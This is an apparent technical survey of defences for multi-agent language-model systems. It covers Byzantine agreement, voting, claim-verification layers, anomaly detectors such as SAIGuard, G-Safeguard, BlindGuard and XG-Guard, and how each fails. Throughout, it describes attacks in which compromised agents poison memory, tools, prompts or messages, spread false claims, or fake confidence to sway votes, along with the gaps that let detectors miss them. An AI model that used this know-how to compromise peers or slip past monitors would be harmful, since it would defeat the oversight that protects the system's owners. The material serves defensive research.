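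The smallest impossible case has three agents, one of them faulty. Suppose the planner tells the coder to use version 4.3, but the reviewer tells the coder, "The planner told me 4.2." If the reviewer is lying, the planner is honest, and the second condition requires the coder to use 4.3. If the planner is lying, it sent the two agents different orders. The coder receives the same messages in both cases and can't tell them apart, so it must use 4.3 in both. By the same reasoning, the reviewer must use 4.2 if that is what the planner told it. A faulty planner can therefore make the two honest agents use different versions, which violates the first condition.

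The same limit applies to larger groups. If six agents could cope with two faulty ones, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so cope with one faulty agent, which was just shown to be impossible.

With four agents, one extra round of messages solves the problem. The planner sends its order to the other three, who tell each other what they received and then follow the majority. If the planner is honest and one recipient lies, the other two each count two votes for the true order against one. If the planner is faulty and sends three different orders, all three recipients end up with the same three orders and apply the same rule, so they still agree. The method needs nine messages for one order with four agents, and two extra rounds and 156 messages with seven agents and two faults.

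The method is proven to work only when every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. Every agent must also be able to write directly to every other, which is not possible in a chain or star network. Honest agents must follow the procedure exactly, and the designer must know an upper limit on the number of faulty agents.

If agents sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, they can reach agreement with any number of faulty agents. The reviewer can show the coder the planner's signed order for 4.2, which proves that the planner gave them different orders.

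The theorem guarantees only agreement, though. If an honest planner misreads the release notes and orders version 4.2, a Byzantine protocol that works perfectly will still lead every agent to install it.

The bound is also stricter than a simple vote needs when the faults are ordinary mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as non-adversarial, so it requires only 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones. For example, seven agents can tolerate three wrong answers because the other four still form a majority. The rule assumes that the votes are counted honestly and that each agent tells all its peers the same thing, so it should not be used where an attacker may control an agent.

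### Voting with language models

Language models fit the classical assumptions poorly. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Byzantine protocols are designed for honest members that behave deterministically and verifiably, whereas a language model's outputs vary and its reasoning is opaque. The number of faulty members may also change. If one compromised agent among seven infects two others, three agents are spreading the false claim, which is more than the network was designed to tolerate. Yang and colleagues add that in networks where agents can join or create new agents, a limit on the faulty share is of little use until someone defines which agents count as members.

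Language models may fail to agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was a valid choice, and no agent had a reason to prefer one over another. Without any faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. With hostile agents added, the honest ones mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

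Warnings had a downside here too. Even when no malicious agents were present, mentioning that there might be some lowered the rate of agreement with the larger model from 75.4% to 59.1%.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, in which groups often failed to agree even when fewer than a third of the agents were hostile. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, not that agents will find it by talking. When software sorted the proposed numbers and removed the highest and lowest few before the agents saw them, agreement rose to about 100%. With two hostile agents and fifteen honest ones at the standard setting, for example, the rate rose from one run in ten to all ten. It stayed at 100% when the software removed more numbers than there were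 hostile agents, so the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents.

The filter is a good example of having ordinary software run the procedure and leaving only the judgement to the model. But the hostile agents pushed towards the extremes of the range, which are the values the filter removes. The filter also needs answers that can be ordered from lowest to highest, so it wouldn't work on three different explanations of why a payment program is safe.

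For answers in words, agents need some other way to rank what they receive. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose that each agent score its own answer and each peer's answer between 0 and 1. The agent then discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring peer answers, where *F* is a fixed number, but only those that score below its own. It revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, weighted answers by the confidence that their senders reported, so a hostile agent could gain influence by claiming to be certain.

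Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o answer 30 commonsense questions in networks of seven agents. One agent in each network was hostile and always claimed full confidence. When every agent could talk to every other, the majority of honest agents ended up right on 16.7% of the questions with CP-WBFT and on 83.3% with the new method.

They also tested four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol against three hostile ones, on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. Three hostile agents out of seven is more than the Byzantine bound allows, but that bound applies to guarantees against every possible behaviour, and the hostile agents in this experiment only repeated a weak model's answers.

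A vote isn't worth holding when the agents are already right. In the same experiment, the four honest agents answered every problem correctly before any discussion, so listening to their peers could only make them worse. Weaker agents gained more from discussion. On another mathematics benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from about 43% to between 55 and 60%, while a stronger Qwen model gained about 3 points. This took 91 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven if each agent had answered once.

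The method has two limits. Each agent needs more than *F* peers, or the filter may leave it with no peers to listen to. It therefore does little for a leaf in a star network, which has only one peer. An agent that is confidently wrong may also give low scores to the peers that could correct it.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

The argument for using several checkers usually relies on multiplying their miss rates. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same errors, their combined miss rate is still 10%, the same as with one checker.

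Real checkers probably fall in between. Suppose all three miss the same 5% of errors, and each also misses others independently, for a total miss rate of 10% per checker. Then about 5% of errors get past all three, fifty times as many as under full independence. A fourth or a tenth checker would hardly change this, because adding checkers reduces only the misses they don't share.

The voting rule matters as well. Suppose each checker also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound messages, independently of the others.

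| Rule for three checkers | Errors missed, independent | Errors missed, fully shared | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the message | 0.1% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Two objections block the message | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% |

The 0.1% figure therefore applies only when a single objection is enough to hold a message, and this rule would delay about one sound message in seven. A majority vote avoids most of those delays but misses 28 times as many errors, even if the checkers are independent.

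Checkers' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also share more errors, so using a better model for every checker may lower each one's miss rate but raise the share of misses they have in common.

Different kinds of checkers may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how general language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort settings, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Errors were defined as disagreements with human graders, so some of the overlap may come from conventions that the graders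 never wrote down.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two ways agreement between agents can mislead in networks run by a single organisation. It calls the first monoculture collapse. In an invented example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, each with its own speciality but all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misreads. All five agents pass their transactions, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

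The second is conformity bias, which arises when agents interact. One agent states something false, the next repeats it, and each repetition makes the claim look better supported, even if no agent was very sure of it at first. Reid and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to be too agreeable. They note that it also affects votes if agents can see how others have voted.

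The two problems need different remedies. Collecting all the votes before showing any of them prevents conformity, and the debates that Becker and colleagues studied suggest that this loses little when only one agent in three is misinformed. But secret ballots would not have helped the bank, because its agents would have made the same mistake independently. It needed agents built on different models, or other evidence. Agents built on different models can still persuade each other of a false claim. The report describes these failures but does not measure how often they happen.

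Replacing a panel with one very good checker creates a single point of failure if the whole network shares that checker.

Yang and colleagues observe that agreement can also overstate the evidence when agents share prompts, context or sources. Sources may be the easiest of these to change. If three reviewers on different models read only the researcher's summary of the release notes, and the summary leaves out the security hole, none of them has a reason to object. A single reviewer that reads the release notes directly has a good chance of finding the hole, even if it runs on the same model as the researcher.

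## Checking the claims in a message before delivery

A reviewer that reads the release notes can find the security hole, but by then the coder may have built a week's work on version 4.2. Developers can catch such errors earlier by having software between the agents check each message before the recipient reads it. The software needs a reference to compare the message with, and how well the check works depends largely on what that reference contains.

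### Well-formed messages with wrong content

Messaging software already checks that a message is syntactically valid, meaning that the receiving program can parse it, but not that it is semantically valid, meaning correct and complete enough for the task. For example, the message "use version 4.2" passes the syntactic check even if the task requires version 4.3.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of message faults by deliberately introducing them into small, running agent networks, a method called fault injection. The networks worked on 100 tasks, including web shopping, site administration and programming, while software dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs with an injected fault, 80.2% failed.

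Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the network carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. Silent failures were most common when the damaged message could still be read. The silent share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing, 26.3% when the content was altered and 10.0% when an old message replaced the current one. No failure was silent when the final handoff of evidence arrived too late or never arrived.

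In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the delivered evidence to support the answer. Under a more lenient rule, some of the silent failures would have counted as successes.

### A record of confirmed claims

Xie and colleagues, whose model of spread appears above, also designed a layer that intercepts every outgoing message to check its claims. The layer does not change the layout of the network.

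The layer first uses GPT-4o mini to split the message into claims that can be checked separately. It then compares them with a provenance graph, which records earlier claims with their sources and times, and links claims that support or contradict each other. Each entry is either confirmed or unverified. A new claim becomes confirmed only if it follows from confirmed entries or evidence from a designated tool supports it.

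A small language model trained to compare pairs of statements gives each new claim one of three labels:

- **Supported:** The claim follows from a confirmed entry. The layer passes it on and records it as confirmed.
- **Contradicted:** The claim conflicts with a confirmed entry. The layer blocks it.
- **Unknown:** The confirmed entries neither support nor contradict the claim.

The network's owner chooses how the layer treats unknown claims. Under the low-intervention policy, the layer tags them as uncertain and passes them on. Under the balanced policy, it verifies those that come from hubs and other influential agents, such as agents that summarise or decide, and tags the rest. Under the strict policy, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer searches a knowledge base and uses GPT-4o mini to assess the evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the claim stays unknown and the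 layer passes it on, tagged as uncertain.

A single contradicted claim stops the whole message. The layer returns the message to the sender with the rejected claim, the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. A cap on retries prevents an endless exchange. Once the sender has no retries left, the layer deletes any claim that is still contradicted and passes on any that is still unknown with a high-risk tag.

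### One false claim on its way to the coder

In the web shop, the record might already contain two confirmed claims, that the planner asked for the safe version and that version 4.3 is the newest. The researcher then writes, "Version 4.3 is the newest, but 4.2 is the safe one." The layer labels the first half as supported because it matches a confirmed entry, and the second half as unknown because no entry confirms or contradicts it.

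Under the low-intervention policy, the coder receives the false claim with an uncertainty tag and may still install 4.2. If the coder then reports that it has installed "the safe version, 4.2", the claim remains unknown. The layer compares new claims only with confirmed ones, so agents can't get a claim accepted by repeating it. The balanced policy gives the same result at first because the researcher is not a hub, but the layer would verify the claim if the planner repeated it in a summary.

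Under the strict policy, the layer searches for evidence straight away. If the knowledge base contains the release notes, the layer finds the security hole, changes the label to contradicted and returns the message. An honest researcher that misread the notes will probably correct the claim. A compromised one may repeat the claim about 4.2 until its retries run out, and the coder then receives only the sentence about the newest version. If the knowledge base doesn't contain the release notes, even the strict policy delivers the false claim with a tag.

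### Results by framework

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in one framework per layout, on 60 tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. Each run contained one false message, which was either worded plainly or framed as a routine instruction or a security warning. The table shows the share of runs in which the final result did not contain the false claim.

| Framework | Policy | Plain | Instruction | Warning |
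|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | Low-intervention | 95.8% | 85.0% | 100% |
| MetaGPT (chain) | Balanced | 97.5% | 88.3% | 100% |
| MetaGPT (chain) | Strict | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Low-intervention | 100% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Balanced | 100% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Strict | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LangGraph (star) | Low-intervention | 94.2% | 58.3% | 76.7% |
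| LangGraph (star) | Balanced | 95.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| LangGraph (star) | Strict | 92.5% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

LangGraph was clearly the weakest case. With messages framed as instructions, verification raised the rate from 58.3% to about 85%. With warnings, all three policies reached only 76.7%, so the remaining infections must have had a cause that more verification does not remove.

In LangGraph, the balanced policy used almost as many tokens as the strict policy, probably because most traffic in a star layout passes through the hub. In AutoGen, which has no hub, it used the same number of tokens as the low-intervention policy and protected about equally well. It was a compromise between the strict and low-intervention policies only in MetaGPT's chain.

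Xie and colleagues also compared the layer with three other defences. With self-reflection, each agent reviews its own output before sending a message. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand work to another. Safe completion is the share of tasks that end in a usable result without the false content.

| Defence | Infection avoided | Safe completion | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
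|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Even the 32% for self-reflection overstates its protection, because most of the successes came from plainly worded messages, which seldom infect an undefended network either. Against the two persuasive framings, self-reflection avoided infection in only 1 to 19% of runs.

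AGrail and the control-flow guard often avoided infection by preventing the network from finishing its work. In LangGraph, with messages framed as instructions, each guard kept the false claim out of 90% of final results, but the network produced no usable results with either one. Xie and colleagues had adapted both guards to this setting, so the originals may do better in the settings they were designed for.

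The strict policy used 2.7 times as many tokens as the low-intervention policy and raised the safe completion rate by five points. These token counts cover only runs that ended safely. If failed runs used about as many tokens, each safe result takes roughly 24,000 tokens with the low-intervention policy, 40,000 with self-reflection, 62,000 with the strict policy and 181,000 with AGrail.

### Labels without blocking

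To find out which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time under the strict policy:

| Part removed | Infection avoided | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |
| Screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| Blocking and return to sender | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| All (no defence) | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |

Without blocking, the layer still checked every claim but let false ones through, which gave the network little protection. It avoided infection in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% for an undefended network, and used almost five times as many tokens.

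Any yes-or-no outcome that succeeds 40% of the time has a standard deviation of 49 points. Xie and colleagues report the same figure for their 40% result without splitting, so it does not alone support their caution that the result varied widely between runs.

The ablation also casts doubt on how much the uncertainty tags help. The low-intervention policy only tags unknown claims, yet it avoided infection in 89% of runs, so most of its protection probably came from blocking claims that contradicted the record. The test tasks told agents which data source or tool to use, so a message that pointed elsewhere would often contradict those instructions. The web shop's planner, by contrast, asked only for "the safe version", so the recommendation of 4.2 contradicts nothing until someone checks the release notes.

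The attacks consisted of a single fixed message. Xie and colleagues did not test attackers that adapt to the layer's responses.

### SAIGuard and the simulated effect of a message

A defence can also look for unusual messages without judging whether they are true. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose simulating what a message would do to the network and blocking the message if the result looks unlike anything in clean runs.

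SAIGuard first uses a language model to turn each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a list of numbers. It converts the new message in the same way and attaches it to the agent about to receive it. A graph neural network then approximates how the message's influence would spread by repeatedly updating each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours. Each update represents one round of communication, and the experiments used two. SAIGuard also combines the agents' numbers into a summary of the whole network.

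A second program, trained only on clean runs, tries to reconstruct these numbers. It does this well for familiar states and badly for strange ones, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. The alarm threshold is

*τ* = median + *k* × 1.4826 × MAD

where the median and the MAD (the median distance of an error from that median) come from errors in clean runs, and *k* sets the sensitivity. With the default *k* = 3, a median error of 0.10 and a MAD of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the network as a whole, exceeds its own threshold.

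The defence blocks harmful messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again. Both agents stay in the network, whereas most earlier defences isolate an agent after it produces suspicious output.

Shi and colleagues tested networks of eight agents in four layouts. The table gives average attack success rates and includes XG-Guard, the best of six earlier defences, for comparison.

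| Target of the attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' prompts | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tools | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages in transit | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

About 80% of SAIGuard's average advantage over XG-Guard comes from the memory attacks. The repair method may account for some of that advantage. When SAIGuard detected a harmful prompt in an attack on an agent, the experimenters' software replaced it with a harmless one. A real defender may not have a harmless replacement ready.

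The simulation also contributes less than the name suggests. On the memory attacks, the full system scored 98.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a version without the simulation scored 96.0. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from recognising odd messages, and predicting their spread adds a modest gain.

SAIGuard would probably let the researcher's claim through, since nothing about it looks unusual. The method also needs clean runs that resemble current work, because an honest message about a new kind of task may look unusual too.

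### Registry checks between agents

Content can also pass between agents through the tools they share. Many systems keep a registry, a list that links each tool's name to the program that runs when an agent calls it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which one agent registers a data-cleaning tool that writes dates with the year first. Another agent later calls the tool by name and expects the month first. Its analysis is wrong, but an ordinary log shows only that the call succeeded.

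Wang's Shadow Registry Validation puts each new entry into a separate copy of the registry. There, software compares the tool's output with a known good output for the same input, looks for unexpected behaviour and checks where the entry came from. Only entries that pass go into the real registry. In a network of agents, the same kind of validation can run at every handoff.

Wang tested checking messages in a chain of four GPT-4o mini agents, the last of which was a validator, and planted unwanted content in the first. Without a defence, the content appeared in the first agent's output in 40 of 100 runs, the second's in 47, the third's in 72 and the validator's in 75. With checks at every handoff, it appeared in none of the 100 final outputs.

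At least one agent was still contaminated in 60 of those runs, compared with 78 without the checks. The average number of contaminated agents fell from 2.34 to 0.74. The checks limited how far the content spread but did not keep it out, so an owner who looked only at the clean results would not know that an agent upstream needed repair.

The perfect score depends on having known good outputs from before the attack. Wang describes the score as an upper bound and says results get worse when the references are made afterwards. A shop may have old reference outputs for its tax calculation, but none for the safety of a library released last week.

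Wang also tested a check that needs no reference outputs, in which a fresh copy of the model examines an answer without seeing the contaminated context. Across eight models, this reduced contamination by 20 to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Validation from outside that context using reference outputs reduced contamination by a median of 100%.

When models reviewed their answers within the contaminated context, the results varied by model. Contamination stayed at 75% in GPT-4o mini, fell from 100% to 55% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and rose from 70% to 80% in Claude Sonnet 4. Wang treats the rise as evidence that self-review can do harm, but the difference was two runs out of 20 and could be chance.

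### When the record is silent

A network that forwards unknown claims, which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts, relies on later agents to preserve both the claims and the warning that they are unverified. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took such claims and passed each one through five agents, which had to write a "concise verified summary" but had no way to verify anything.

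When the same small model played all five agents, 62.7% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end, and 11.4% ended up contradicting it. In a chain of five different models, only 31.3% kept their meaning. The largest drop in the mixed chain came at the fourth model, so the lower figure may be due more to that model than to mixing models in general.

Cao and Dou then attached a record to each claim with its support status, source, evidence and history. In the same-model chains, 97.0% of claims now kept their meaning, and the share of unsupported additions in the final text fell from 31% to 2%. However, the agents had to return the claim in a fixed field instead of free text, which may have encouraged them to copy it. They reproduced the whole record correctly only 84 to 94% of the time at each step, so ordinary software should carry the record where possible. The survey *From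 Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that such a record also name the sender and receiver, so that someone can later work out which agent introduced a claim and which failed to verify it.

A claim that is passed on intact and correctly labelled "unsupported" may still be false, and the ablation by Xie and colleagues suggests that agents mostly ignore labels. Instead of only labelling claims whose truth is unknown, a cautious owner could hold them back whenever they would lead to an action that is hard to undo.

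Checking a message against a record of facts won't catch a harmful preference, because a preference is neither true nor false. Wang planted preferences such as "always recommend Python", and all three models tested still followed them after 20 turns of conversation. Comparing an agent's output with known good outputs can reveal a planted preference, because the preference changes what the agent recommends.

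A search for contradictions also misses omissions. The selective researcher described earlier, which praises 4.2 truthfully but never mentions the security hole, could have every claim labelled "supported". Checking against a list of required contents works better here. Zhou and colleagues checked messages for the evidence that a task required, and fetched it again if it was missing or inconsistent. Success with incomplete messages rose from 55.6% to 100% in their main test. The web shop could require every version recommendation to include the library's list of known security holes.

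This kind of check can be useful even when the final results look fine. In a network with a second route for evidence, every test run with faults succeeded without protection, but an agent accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of them. The check removed these errors. Fetching evidence only after a failed check also reduced web requests in fault-free runs by 13 to 15% compared with fetching it every time.

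### When the record is wrong

A wrong entry does more damage than a missing one, because the layer treats it as true. Imagine that the shop's record confirmed "4.2 is safe" in spring, before anyone knew of the hole. In autumn, the researcher reports the hole, which contradicts the confirmed entry. Under the rules of Xie and colleagues, the layer would return the report to the researcher with the outdated entry as evidence, and after the last retry it would delete the warning. It wouldn't verify the warning, because it verifies only unknown claims. Xie and colleagues did not test such a case, but their design needs some way to reopen confirmed entries.

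Outdated records caused all the errors in Ghosh's stricter design, which requires each claim to carry records that the sending agent cannot write. The receiver classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed. Of the 712 false messages in the collection described earlier, it rejected 626, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten had genuine but outdated records, such as a passed test for code that someone had since changed. The records prove only that an event happened, so the receiver can't tell from them whether the result still holds. The design also assumes that the service that signs the records is honest.

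Errors can also enter the record when claims are compared. The small model that Xie and colleagues used to label claims wrongly accepted 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 20.5%, although its overall accuracy was higher (78.8% against 71.2%). The small model is the better choice because each false "supported" label creates a confirmed entry that can be used to confirm later claims. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, in which the 2.3% would be a single mistake, so its true rate of false acceptance could be several times higher.

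Fetching the evidence again corrects an error only if the new copy comes by a route the fault has not reached. Zhou and colleagues showed this with 18 runs per condition. When they corrupted only the first handoff in a one-way chain, checking and fetching again raised successful runs from 0 to 18. When they also corrupted the new deliveries in the same way, no run succeeded. A network with a second, direct route from the worker to the final decision still succeeded in every run until they corrupted that route too.

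For the web shop, a second message from the same researcher is therefore poor evidence that 4.2 is safe, even if it gives new reasons. The layer should instead get the release notes from the library's publisher.

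## Finding the compromised agent

Checking the publisher's release notes corrects one false claim about one library. If an attacker controls the researcher agent, its next false claim may concern a different library and need a separate check. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that judge agents instead of messages. These detectors consider what an agent has written over several rounds, how the agent differs from its peers, and how those peers reacted. A single recommendation of version 4.2 may be an honest mistake, but an agent that repeats it after two peers have objected is more suspicious. Detectors can also use a model's internal activations, but the ones described below use text and records of what the agents did.

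### The source and the agents it has infected

A successful attack makes honest agents resemble the attacker. In the first round, only the researcher writes that 4.2 is safe. By the third, the planner and the coder may write it too and give their own reasons, so a detector that reads only that round can hardly identify which agent started it. If the network then cuts off the coder, it loses an honest agent that a correction might have fixed, and the researcher keeps sending false claims.

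Message order is useful but imperfect evidence of which agent is compromised. The first agent to state a false claim may be honest but have read a planted web page, or two agents may have made the same mistake independently.

In *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method that found the attacker about 93% of the time. When it failed, it flagged the agents that the attack had affected most. They argue that cutting off these agents still makes the network safer. This is plausible because infected agents also spread the attacker's claim, but the attacker stays connected.

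### A graph of who wrote what to whom

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs at the end of every round of discussion. Most later detectors build on it or compete with it.

It first turns the discussion into a graph, in which each agent is a node and each communication link is an edge. As in SAIGuard, a language model converts the text into lists of numbers. Each agent gets a list based on everything it has written so far, and each link gets one based on all the messages sent along it. The lists always have the same length, however many messages the agents have exchanged.

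A graph neural network then updates each agent's list several times, using the lists of the peers that agent reads and the messages between them. After two updates, the coder's list also reflects what the researcher's peers wrote. This should make it easier to detect that the coder's claim about 4.2 followed the researcher's.

Finally, the network converts each agent's list into a probability *p* that the agent is under attack. Before the next round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

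The network learns from past discussions in which someone has labelled the attacked agents. For each agent, it estimates the probability *p* that the agent was attacked. The penalty is −ln *p* for an attacked agent and −ln(1 − *p*) for an honest one. For an attacked agent, the penalty is therefore 0.11 if *p* is 0.9, but 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to make the average penalty small.

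Wang and colleagues got their labels by staging the attacks. They ran networks of GPT-4o mini agents with between 20% and 100% of all possible links and made some agents attackers. The attacks changed an agent's instructions, used its tools or planted false content in its memory. An organisation that has never been attacked would have to stage its own attacks, and could stage only the kinds its developers had thought of.

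The labels may also not clearly distinguish source agents from infected ones. Wang and colleagues formally describe a set of attacked agents that grows from round to round as the attacker corrupts others. A detector that learns this definition well will flag the coder along with the researcher.

### What G-Safeguard reduced

The main tests covered chains, trees, stars and random layouts with five language models. The attack success rate was the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. When attackers altered instructions, G-Safeguard lowered this rate after three rounds by an average of 21 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions and 22 on another. The average reduction was about 13 points for tool attacks and 15 for memory attacks. On school mathematics, the attack barely spread, so there was little to prevent.

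The defence helped by stopping wrong answers from spreading. In a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, for example, 25% of agents were wrong before they had talked to each other. After three rounds, this rose to 74% without the defence and 29% with it. The rate also includes ordinary mistakes, so even a perfect detector would not have brought it to zero.

When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it, by 3 to 8 points in all four layouts. This may be because G-Safeguard cut off honest agents whose messages would have steered the others away from the attack, but the results do not show whether it did.

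G-Safeguard, trained on networks of eight agents, also worked in much larger ones. It reduced the attack success rate from 26% to zero with 20 agents, from 51% to 12% with 65 and from 23% to 2% with 80.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector cannot prevent the first infections, because it needs messages to analyse. If the coder installs 4.2 in the first round, a correct verdict at the end of that round comes too late to protect the payment program.

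### Learning from clean runs alone

The need for labelled attacks was a serious weakness. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on altered instructions and tested it on poisoned memories. They measured detection by AUC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. G-Safeguard scored 60 to 64, compared with 94 to 96 on the same memory attacks in their main test.

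BlindGuard trains only on runs without attacks. It creates artificial attackers by shifting the embedding of an honest agent's text (the vector that represents it) in a random direction, by 80% of the vector's magnitude. It then learns to place honest agents close together and the artificial attackers far from them. It represents each agent by combining the embedding of the agent's own text with the average embedding of its neighbours' texts and the average over the whole network.

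In use, the suspicion score of agent *i* among *N* agents is

*score(i)* = −(1/*N*) ∑ⱼ similarity(*i*, *j*)

so an agent gets a high score when its description differs from everyone else's. On the memory attacks that G-Safeguard had not trained for, BlindGuard scored 73 to 79. Over all attacks and layouts it scored between 60 and 94. It added little delay, raising the average time for three rounds from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

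Much of this detection comes from plain differences in wording and meaning. When Miao and colleagues applied the same score to the original text lists without training, the average AUC over four layouts was 70 for altered instructions and 73 for poisoned memories. Training raised them to 79 and 75.

BlindGuard also had an advantage in the tests because it always flagged the three most suspicious agents, and each network had exactly three compromised ones. In a clean network, this rule would flag three honest agents every time. Miao and colleagues therefore also tried flagging any agent above a fixed suspicion score. This worked about as well in chains and trees, but in a star with poisoned memories the attack success rate was 16% instead of 9%.

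Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used the same test setting to address another weakness. A detector that reduces each message to one list of numbers may miss a short harmful phrase in a long, ordinary message, because the phrase hardly changes the overall meaning. Their system, XG-Guard, also gives every token its own list. It averages these lists over all agents to find the theme of the discussion, then measures how far each message and each token is from that theme.

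For tool attacks in a tree, the message score alone gave an AUC of 91, but simply averaging it with the token score gave only 48, slightly worse than guessing. A few striking words can shift the theme towards the attack, which makes the honest agents look abnormal. XG-Guard therefore multiplies the token score by its covariance with the message score. If the two scores tend to rank agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score. This correction raised the AUC to 99.6.

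Across all attacks and layouts, XG-Guard's AUC ranged from 87 to 99.6, close to G-Safeguard's, although XG-Guard used no labelled attacks. It also highlights the words that made an agent look suspicious, such as "should be accepted as accurate" in one example and "find the personal details" in another, though it sometimes highlights punctuation marks too. The network's owner can check the highlighted words before cutting an agent off.

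Better detection did not always mean less damage. On commonsense questions in random layouts, XG-Guard scored 91 for detection and BlindGuard scored 75, yet the attack success rate after three rounds was 25% with both.

### Tracing an answer back

An agent can behave oddly without affecting the result, so Wu and colleagues' method starts from the network's final answer and works backwards to find which agents shaped it.

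The method treats each agent in each round as a separate node, so messages always lead from one round to the next. A language model outside the network scores every message. The score *g* is 1 if the receiver's next output agrees with the message, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if the message made little difference. In the last round, an agent's node scores 1 if it gave the same answer as the network as a whole and −1 if it did not. Every earlier node gets the average over the *k* nodes it wrote to:

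*Score(i)* = (1/*k*) ∑ⱼ *gᵢⱼ* × *Score(j)*

Suppose all four web shop agents discuss the version for two rounds. The researcher insists on 4.2, the other three reject it, and the network chooses 4.3. In the last round, the researcher scores −1 and the others score 1. In the first round, agents that score 1 rejected all three of the researcher's messages, so its node scores −1. Two agents that score 1 agreed with the planner's message, and the researcher, which scores −1, rejected it. That rejection counts as −1 × −1 = 1, so the planner's node scores 1, as do the coder's and the reviewer's.

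The researcher averages −1 over both rounds, and everyone else averages 1. The method flags an agent if its average distance from the others is at least 1.5. The researcher's average distance is 2 and the planner's is (0 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 0.67, as is that of each remaining agent, so the method flags only the researcher.

The calculation works less well when the attack succeeds. If the researcher convinces everyone in the second round, all four agents score 1 in that round. In the first round, the researcher scores 1 and the other three score −1, because everyone has since abandoned what those three wrote. The researcher therefore averages 1 and the others average 0. The researcher still has the highest average, but its distance is only 1, below the threshold.

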